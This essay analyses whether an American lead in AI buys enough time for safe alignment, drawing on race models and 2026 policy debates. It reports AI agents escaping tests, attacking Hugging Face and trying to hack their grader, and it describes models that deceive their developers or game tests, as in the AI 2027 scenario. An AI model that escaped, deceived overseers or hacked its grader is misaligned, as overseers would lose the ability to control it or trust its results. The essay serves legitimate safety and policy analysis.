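Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on a lead of two or three years. He assumes ten years of military progress in one year, so an eight-month lead would equal less than seven years of ordinary progress. A three-month pause would reduce that to about four years. Armies with equipment four years apart fight on fairly equal terms.

Technology alone probably doesn't explain the Gulf War's outcome either. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that advanced weapons produced such a lopsided result only because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. In his view, a more skillful army with the same equipment would have inflicted much heavier losses.

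Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could be decisive if AI improves itself. If each generation of models builds the next one faster, a few months might separate ordinary systems from superintelligence. For example, if research became ten times as fast, a country eight months ahead would make almost seven years of progress at the old pace before its rival reached the point where the speed-up began, and its systems would be far more capable.

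This argument is stronger than it was when he made it in 2024. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, though with a wide range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports these conclusions because Anthropic removed so much of it.

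Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) considers what this implies for a runaway acceleration. It divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings make Davidson more confident in the first step and somewhat more confident in the third. The second is still doubtful because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a lab with a million AI researchers might spend most of its time waiting for chips. Labs have doubled their speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the most skeptical views, but the limit could still appear later. Some discoveries may also work only in larger models, which would require more chips. Davidson concludes that a runaway acceleration is more likely than he had thought but "far from inevitable."

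If computing power becomes the limit, the country with more chips accelerates more, which favors the United States. But progress would also be slower, so the follower would have longer to react.

### From better AI to military power

Even a large lead in ability is decisive only if the leader can turn it into working weapons before the follower catches up. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that this happens quickly. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed almost everything armies did. They argue that such technologies affect military power broadly but only after a long delay, because the benefits arrive through the wider economy. Factories have to change how they produce things, and workers and soldiers have to learn new skills. Countries with a strong industrial base in the new technology gain the most, whether or not they invented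 it.

China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to ciw.news. If military power comes from factories that use AI well, America's eight-month lead in AI models may matter less than China's lead in manufacturing.

Ding and Dafoe were writing about a technology that people had to learn to use, and superintelligent AI could do much of the learning itself. It could redesign a factory or write the software for a drone swarm in days. But someone would still have to pour concrete, ship parts and test the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up this work, but somebody has to build the first robots. Cyberweapons need no factories, so they are probably the best candidate for a sudden advantage.

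In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" first among the five problems. They also observe that breakthroughs have rarely produced one, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to a decisive lead. Fearon, in the collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, rejected the idea that AGI could make a disarming strike reliable. Such a strike has to succeed almost completely. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600 warheads. An attack that destroyed 98 percent of 600 would leave 12, enough to kill millions of people. AI might find every submarine and mobile launcher, and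 missile defenses might stop whatever survived. But the leading state could not test the whole plan in advance, so a president who ordered the strike would risk losing several cities if the software failed against the real enemy. A rival that saw the strike coming could also disperse its forces or build more missiles.

The arguments from past wars suggest that a decisive advantage would require a lead closer to years than to months, unless AI progress becomes extremely fast. A superintelligence might still find a route to such an advantage that nobody has thought of.

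Parrack describes a more modest advantage for the United States. With nine times China's computing power, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, even if the two countries' models were equally good. It could then use several defensive systems against each attacking one. This would matter in a long rivalry and does not depend on being first, but it would not disarm China.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more broadly that racing is not in the interest even of powerful states, partly because its advocates overrate the benefits. They think finishing first is valuable mainly if it lets the winner dominate the loser completely, and they question whether it would. They also think that racing substantially increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that cooperation could secure most of the same benefits at much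 lower risk.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that racing raises the American chance of finishing first from 70 percent to 90 percent. Racing would then cut the chance of Chinese domination from 30 percent to 10 percent if the winner were certain to dominate, but only from 7.5 percent to 2.5 percent if the winner had a one-in-four chance of dominating. Even if Chinese domination meant permanent dictatorship, that five-point reduction would justify racing only if racing added less than about five points to the risk of something equally bad, such as a nuclear war or losing control of the AI.

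## Can the leader align its own AI in the time a lead buys?

The United States has a lead of roughly six to nine months, which limits how long it could slow down without being overtaken. Nobody knows whether that is enough time to make a superintelligence safe. It depends on how hard alignment turns out to be and how well developers use the time. A few researchers have planned in some detail what they would do with a lead of this size, and they are not confident that their plans would work.

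### How to spend a lead

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes one such plan, a very rough draft by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and a co-author. They assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and will make large sacrifices to keep control of its AI.

The company keeps improving its models until they are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety research from people, and only then stops making them more capable. It waits until then because stronger models do more useful safety work, so a month of delay achieves more late in the process than early on. But models this capable may be scheming, which means hiding their real aims from their developers, so the company has to monitor and restrict them while they work.

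The pause uses up most of the lead. The company shifts its computing power and staff to alignment, and its AI systems do much of the research. If the models then look trustworthy enough, the company hands over to them. AI systems then do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions. The company saves part of its lead for this stage because its AI needs time to develop those successors safely.

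AI could greatly speed up safety research, but people still have to check the results. Suppose AI systems work ten times as fast as human researchers. If they could do everything, a six-month pause would produce 60 months' worth of research. If a fifth of the work still had to proceed at human speed, the overall speed-up would be 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, and the same pause would produce about 21 months' worth. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise that above 30 months. Greenblatt and his co-author expect human understanding to be the bottleneck, which is one reason they would not make the models smarter during the pause.

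The company could save time by checking less, but it would then be trusting systems that may not be trustworthy. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* raises this problem about Google's plan to use AI to align AI. For the plan to work, the AI that helps must already be aligned, or people must be able to spot its misalignment or supervise it in a way that works even if it is misaligned. Google must also choose to spend enough computing power on alignment. A weaker AI may be easier to align than a stronger one, so the plan isn't necessarily circular, but the weaker AI must still be good enough to help.

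*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes such a decision. A fictional American lab finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving it, while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the lab carries on and AI eventually kills all humans.

In the slowdown ending, the lab cuts off the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, brings in outside researchers and catches the model lying. It shuts Agent-4 down and returns to an older model. It then builds successors that reason in plain English so people can read their thinking. Meanwhile, the government gives the lab its American competitors' computing power, which makes up for the delay.

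The alignment work in the scenario succeeds within months only because its writers chose that outcome, and they warn that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The scenario is useful for showing what a government and a lab might do, and in what order, but it is not evidence that two months would be enough. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, though the choice his characters face doesn't depend on the year.

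### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes strategies by how much political will they require and how much time they allow for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
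| D | A small team inside a company | No real lead to spend, only limited computing power |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a serious effort. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45 percent and describes that plan as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

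Safe racing is Plan B if the government takes charge and Plan C if it leaves the job to a company. The United States currently leads by six to nine months, which is less than the year Plan B requires. Plan A, the safest on the list, depends on international cooperation.

Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that people worried about AI takeover should work mainly on Plans C and D, after considering how likely each level of political will was. An advocate of safe racing could similarly argue that Plan A is better but probably won't happen, so it makes sense to prepare for something worse.

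The percentages are one researcher's judgment, not the output of a model, so the ranking deserves more trust than the numbers. The later roadmap for Plan C is gloomier in tone, calling a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the advice.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, now argues for much more time than any national lead could provide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 report in which he and his colleagues recommend a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. They want the most dangerous stage of development to take many years, maybe a decade, instead of one year.

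### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks winning the race to AGI would not help. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) attacks the entente strategy that Amodei had proposed that same month. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds it before anybody knows how to control it.

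The argument depends on the claim that AGI will arrive before a way to control it. Tegmark notes that forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. AI companies spent much less on alignment than on capability. He argues that most of what they called alignment trained models not to say bad things, which may leave the models' goals unchanged.

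He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI, and he would not accept trade secrecy as a company's excuse for withholding one. A company that lost the race would still be better off if the winner controlled its AI than if unaligned machines took over, so it should want its competitors to have the plan.

Tegmark wants countries to stop racing and build what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve specific goals. Developers would have to give a numerical guarantee of safety before releasing AGI, and before even developing it if they might lose control. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and to coordinate afterwards. Tegmark agrees with advocates of safe racing that a country can make its own AI safe without waiting for a treaty, but in his view this means not building AGI yet.

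One of several good objections in the comments was that "suicide" assumes too much, because there are plausible plans for alignment. This reader's own plan would make an AI agent compare the likely results of any major action with its instructions and a set of ethical rules before acting. Tegmark told another reader that their plan contained no proofs or numerical limits on the risk. Both sides have a point, since a plan might work even if nobody can show in advance that it will.

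Another reader objected to the game theory. If China will build AGI whatever the United States does, and American racing doesn't increase the danger, then the United States should race even if a takeover is very likely, because racing gives it some chance of having a controlled AI of its own. Tegmark therefore has to show either that China would also hold back or that racing increases the danger. He argues that racing makes both sides cut corners, and he believes Chinese leaders take the risk more seriously than Western ones. One of his critics found the evidence about China fairly weak.

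A third exchange concerned dictatorship. Some people fear permanent authoritarian rule more than they fear losing control of AI. But a human dictator can use AI to rule forever only if people still control it, so, as a reader pointed out:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(permanent dictatorship | people keep control) × P(people keep control)

Two people might both put the first term on the right at 60 percent. If one thinks people have a 90 percent chance of keeping control and the other thinks 20 percent, the first will put the overall chance of permanent dictatorship at 54 percent and the second at 12 percent. Much of the disagreement about China may be a disagreement about alignment.

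The objection that matters most for international agreements is that a lab could build a dangerous AI in isolation and study it before releasing it. Its government would then have evidence of how dangerous the system was, which would help it decide what treaties to seek and how to enforce them. Someone who believes this may want to race even after accepting that nobody can release the system safely. Warnings about the danger could make that person race harder, to find out what rivals are about to have. The argument fails if the AI can escape from the lab, and the reader who raised the objection worried that there might be no chance to recover from the first escape.

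### What happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents provided unplanned evidence of this kind when they broke out of their tests and into Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents.

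These agents were clearly not aligned, because they did things their developer did not intend. They also escaped from a test while far less capable than a superintelligence, which makes plans to study stronger AI in isolation less likely to work. But the episode helped change Amodei's mind, so the hope that a real example would persuade people more than an argument was partly right.

The agents' attempt to hack their grader points to a weakness in the standard way of training models. Training rewards high scores, and a model can sometimes earn them by gaming the grading instead of doing what people want. A lab could not fix this just by testing more carefully.

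Interpretability is one way to catch a model that games its tests. Researchers examine the model's internal activity to try to work out what it is doing and why. Anthropic's researchers would use interpretability when they audit a new model, alongside other methods such as prompting the model outside its usual role as an assistant.

### Amodei changes his mind

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the United States and China were neck and neck, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead without very strong evidence of danger. He favored export controls, which would keep China behind. In early 2026 he published another long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* still described Amodei's company as committed to racing to superintelligence.

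By September, Amodei was arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, he said, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the incident with OpenAI's agents made him fear that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

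Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models offer almost endless insight. The roadmap's reason for pausing late is similar. His argument suggests that the United States lost less than critics think by not slowing down earlier.

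He proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He does not want to halt training, but he believes that even an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

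Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if democracies slowed down more, those projects would pull ahead and might then lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to block smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. China's government called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That response is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a different deal, because Amodei's plan combined a slowdown with new limits on China.

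He wants 12 to 24 months, but under his own rule the current lead allows only six to nine, leaving him three to 18 months short. In May, Anthropic hoped that better export controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would be just enough, though it would leave little or nothing for a decisive advantage. Without a lead that long, China has to slow down too.

*America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. The roadmap suggests that it might, because if China depends on leaked American models and methods, an early slowdown would barely shorten the lead, and American companies might match the pace China could manage on its own. But this conflicts with the effort to stop copying. Better security and limits on distillation lengthen the lead, but they also leave China with only its own progress.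 An American pause does not slow that progress, so each month of pausing shortens the lead by a full month.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming it will obey China's leaders. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions both dangers and says that China could dominate democracies even if it avoided the alignment risks. A better criticism is that Amodei says American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, only months after American AI agents attacked another company.

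Amodei still believes that democracies must stay ahead, but he now favors negotiating with China from a modest lead instead of winning first. In 2024 he expected China to come to terms after a coalition of democracies had isolated it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), which is mainly about American legislation, he again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China now, while keeping its export controls. He also welcomes the new channel for reporting incidents.

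### Could anyone know that the time was enough?

At the end of its pause, the leader would have to decide whether its AI was safe enough to proceed. Anthropic has described a method in which researchers test a model for misalignment, look for the cause of any problem, undo part of the training and try again. They stop when the model "appears, as best we can tell, to be well aligned," or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

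Repeated attempts make a passing result less convincing than it looks. Let *q* be the chance that any one attempt produces an aligned model, and *c* the chance that the tests catch a misaligned one. If aligned models always pass and the lab keeps trying until one does, the chance that the model it accepts is misaligned is:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]

If one attempt in five produces an aligned model, and the tests pass every aligned model and catch 90 percent of misaligned ones, about 29 percent of the models that pass will be misaligned. If the tests catch 99 percent, that share falls to about 4 percent. But a lab cannot measure the catch rate without knowing which of its models are misaligned. It can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the tests catch it, although a model that became deceptive by itself may hide its misalignment better. The catch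 rate may also fall as models get better at recognizing tests.

Success in aligning weaker models would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to stronger ones. A reader's comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology* points out that in *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile, and only Agent-4 works against its makers, so there is little misalignment to find before Agent-3. If real AI develops like this, a government won't learn how much time it needs until it has built the dangerous model and already made most of its choices about the lead.

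Tegmark wants the kind of failure rate that regulators demand for jet engines, which he says must fail less than 0.0001 percent of the time per hour. Engineers can run many engines for many hours and count the failures. An AI developer can also run millions of tests, but it cannot safely give a superintelligence even one real opportunity to take over. The developer would have to infer what the system would do from tests the system might recognize, or find a theory of alignment good enough to replace such tests, and no developer can do either today.

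It is much easier to show that a lab needs more time, because if audits keep finding deception, the lab is not finished. In a race, though, it may not have more time. Greenblatt and his co-author expect that a company in this position would sometimes have to go ahead despite substantial risk, without knowing exactly how large it was. Alternatively, the company could let a competitor overtake it, devote everything to safety and give the results to whoever was now in front. They think company heads would probably refuse to do this, and a government that feared Chinese domination would have even more reason to refuse.

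No evidence available in late 2026 shows that six to nine months would be enough. It might be, if alignment is easier than expected or AI is very good at safety research, but the leader would have to act before it was sure. An agreement that also slowed China would let both countries wait for better evidence. They would still need a way to tell whether a system is safe, and researchers might not find one even in the ten years in Plan A.

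## What do models of technology races say about safety?

Even if six to nine months were enough to align a superintelligence, the leader would still have to choose to use them for that. Economists and political scientists study that choice with game theory, by defining a simple race and working out what each side would do if it knew the other was reasoning the same way. Such models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but they can't predict whether the United States will be careful.

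Most models of technology races include a trade-off between safety and performance. Testing and alignment take time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead.

### How much safety does a lead buy?

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

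A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Or it can undercut the leader. To win, it must lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth almost *s* − Δ. Undercutting therefore pays if

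*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking this, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.75, which reduces the chance of disaster to 25 percent. The table gives the chance of disaster for other combinations of lead and enmity.

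| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A longer lead increases the leader's safety, as Aschenbrenner argued. So does less enmity, which he did not discuss. Safety depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A policy that lengthens the lead can therefore reduce safety if it raises enmity by a larger proportion. For example, if export controls lengthened a lead from 0.3 to 0.36 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.45.

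The lead here is measured in safety rather than months, so a follower could make up a lead of 0.3 by giving up 0.3 of its safety. Dividing the lead in months by the months a developer would save by skipping every precaution gives a rough conversion. Amodei wants 12 to 24 extra months for alignment work. If a careless follower saved that much time, a lead of six to nine months would be worth between 0.25 and 0.75. If safety precautions delayed a developer by only a few days, as Scott Alexander estimated for the bills of 2025, the leader would have no reason to cut corners.

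With the same numbers, an agreement could make both sides better off. At a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.4, racing is worth 0.75 to the leader and 0.45 to the follower. If the follower could promise not to undercut the leader on safety, the leader could choose total safety, and the two would get 1 and 0.6. But once the leader had chosen total safety, the follower could get 0.7 by breaking its promise, so the leader would need verification. At enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing from the agreement because it gets 0 either way.

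### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, which means the gap in skill between teams can be up to twice what a team could gain by skipping all precautions.

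| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result has less reason to take the risk. When everyone's capability is known, teams that are close together have a strong reason to cut corners. If µ and enmity are both low, however, the ranking of the last two rows reverses, and the race is safer when teams know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

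A race with more teams is usually more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take big risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favoring research in which taking risks saves little time. They also note that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build trust.

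Later models of competing companies give mixed results too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on the size of the market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early in order to be first, or may hold back so that a rival runs the first experiment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the speed of rival labs.

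### What if the loser finishes its system too?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race ends when the first team succeeds, so the loser's system can harm nobody and only the winner's safety matters. This is stated explicitly in a footnote. Critics of safe racing dispute this assumption because a Chinese superintelligence might still escape its developers' control after an American one had worked perfectly.

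Disaster can become much more likely if the follower also finishes its system. At a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the follower stays right behind by choosing 0.45. If the follower later finished its system at that level, and the two risks were independent, the chance that both systems worked would be 0.75 × 0.45, or about 34 percent, so the chance of disaster would rise from 25 percent to 66 percent. At enmity of 1, the follower takes no precautions, so disaster would be certain if it finished. The follower might become more careful after losing, or the winner might stop it from finishing, but safe racing would then depend on the follower's caution or the winner's power, which the formula doesn't include.

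*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) partly relaxes the premise that only the winner's safety matters. In one version of its model, overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. The loser's carelessness then does direct damage, and each state also takes fewer precautions because it gets only part of their benefit. When states don't know their own capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the two sides' safety levels count equally, each state chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner's counted, unless it would have chosen complete safety in that case.

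### Races that the better team can lose

The team with the highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a parameter, *m*, which they call decisiveness. It measures how reliably better performance wins the race, and has nothing to do with whether the winner gains a decisive advantage over its rival. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

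e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant and not enmity. A state that is ahead by 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/*e*), the formula derived above.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety is more likely to help a state win. Decisiveness also affects whether open information makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or close and race harder. In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, open information made the race safer than private information when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above.

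Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet physicists published important results on nuclear fission while nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible. Once success looked likely, the Americans stopped publishing and hurried. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some of his colleagues still worried about it up to the first test in 1945. The example is imperfect, because the physicists had calculated that the danger was improbable. But it suggests that developers may become less careful as they approach their goal, which is when Greenblatt's plan for aligning AI requires them to slow down.

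Their second example is the supposed missile gap. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. In the version of the model where each state knows only its own capability, states that think they are weak take the biggest risks. A government that followed Michael Kuiken's recommendation to always assume China may be secretly ahead would behave like a weak state even while leading.

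The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases aren't a test of it. Building too many missiles is also a different mistake from building unsafe ones.

### Followers with little to lose

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait until it knows more. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

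A longer lead does not always make this race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that if the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower won't use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up. But a capable follower that fears defeat may use one while it is still behind, because it would probably lose if it waited. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, since it can then win without taking that risk. Its recklessness can also push the leader to take more risk.

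China in 2026 looks more like the second kind of follower. It is months behind, not decades, and many of its officials may see American supremacy as a serious threat. An advocate of safe racing could reply that the United States should get so far ahead that gambling becomes pointless. That might work, but the American lead would have to grow through the dangerous range first.

Progress on safety can also backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, each use of a state's most powerful version of the technology carries some risk of disaster. When that risk is above about 20 percent, both states can hold back from using their most powerful versions. When it is below about 17 percent, both always use them. A safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and greater enmity makes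 safety progress less likely to backfire, because very hostile states would take the risk anyway.

Stafford and colleagues also identify a defensive reason to race. A state may deploy a risky system early to prevent a more careless rival from deploying one first. Many advocates of safe racing believe something similar. Deploying first works in the model because a victory ends the game, so the loser can no longer cause a disaster.

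### Developers who copy whoever is winning

The models described above assume that everyone calculates perfectly. Evolutionary models assume instead that developers copy whatever has been working for others. The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have developed several, beginning with *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In these models, a careless developer moves faster than a careful one but may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

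Their result for short races is easy to derive if the prize for winning is much larger than anything a developer earns along the way. Let the prize be 1, let carelessness multiply speed by *v*, and let *p* be the chance that a careless developer suffers a disaster. Measure each developer's average earnings over the time the race takes:

- Two careful developers each win half the time and earn 1/2.
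- Two careless developers finish *v* times as fast and each earn (1 − *p*)*v*/2.
- A careless developer facing a careful one always gets there first and earns (1 − *p*)*v*, while the careful one earns nothing.

Carelessness makes development *v* times as fast but carries a risk *p* of disaster. Two developers do better if both are careful than if both are careless when *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. But when a developer is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival, carelessness earns more as long as *p* < 1 − 1/(3*v*). When *v* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better if all were careful. Above 78 percent, the risk is high enough that caution spreads by itself.

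When the risk is below 33 percent, the developers are better off if everyone is careless, and Han and his co-authors warn that regulation could then do harm. But this comparison counts only what developers earn. A one-in-three chance of human extinction is not acceptable to the public, even if a company might accept the same chance of losing a prize.

When the race is long, income along the way matters more, and the danger can be too much caution instead of too little. The right policy depends partly on how soon somebody will win, which nobody knows for AI. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) finds a more flexible solution for short races. Developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and others punish those who break the promise. This led to good outcomes at every level of risk in the model, but it requires somebody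 to detect and punish cheating.

### When can rivals slow down together?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two competing companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. Companies that race always go at full speed. Under pacing, the leader waits near the threshold for the follower to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

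Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster per unit of time jumps from zero to λ once the leader passes the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profits from racing outweigh the danger, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
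- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research advanced at 90 percent of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would be enough to support restraint.

The middle case is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the race between the United States and China. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader waits for its rival to catch up if it expects the rival to show restraint afterward. With the same technology, a leader that expects the rival to keep racing will race too, because waiting is then worth about 1.5 percent less than racing.

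Even in the third case, high risk does not guarantee safety. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, a pause would have to be long and the companies would be in danger throughout, so the leader may prefer to keep going. Waiting too long to slow down can therefore remove the leader's incentive to do so.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. If a company can see its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases its models, the rival can race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it builds. In the middle case, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough, and the limit depends on the danger. With the values above and a discount rate of 3, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay under which restraint can last about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR has begun to do,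 could shorten the delay. Amodei's first proposed step, to give evaluators the same access as employees, would also shorten it if the evaluators could report what they saw to rivals.

In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops can never start again. They point out that the danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it continues if only one of the two companies stops. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but if the delay in finding out is long enough, they may race until disaster strikes.

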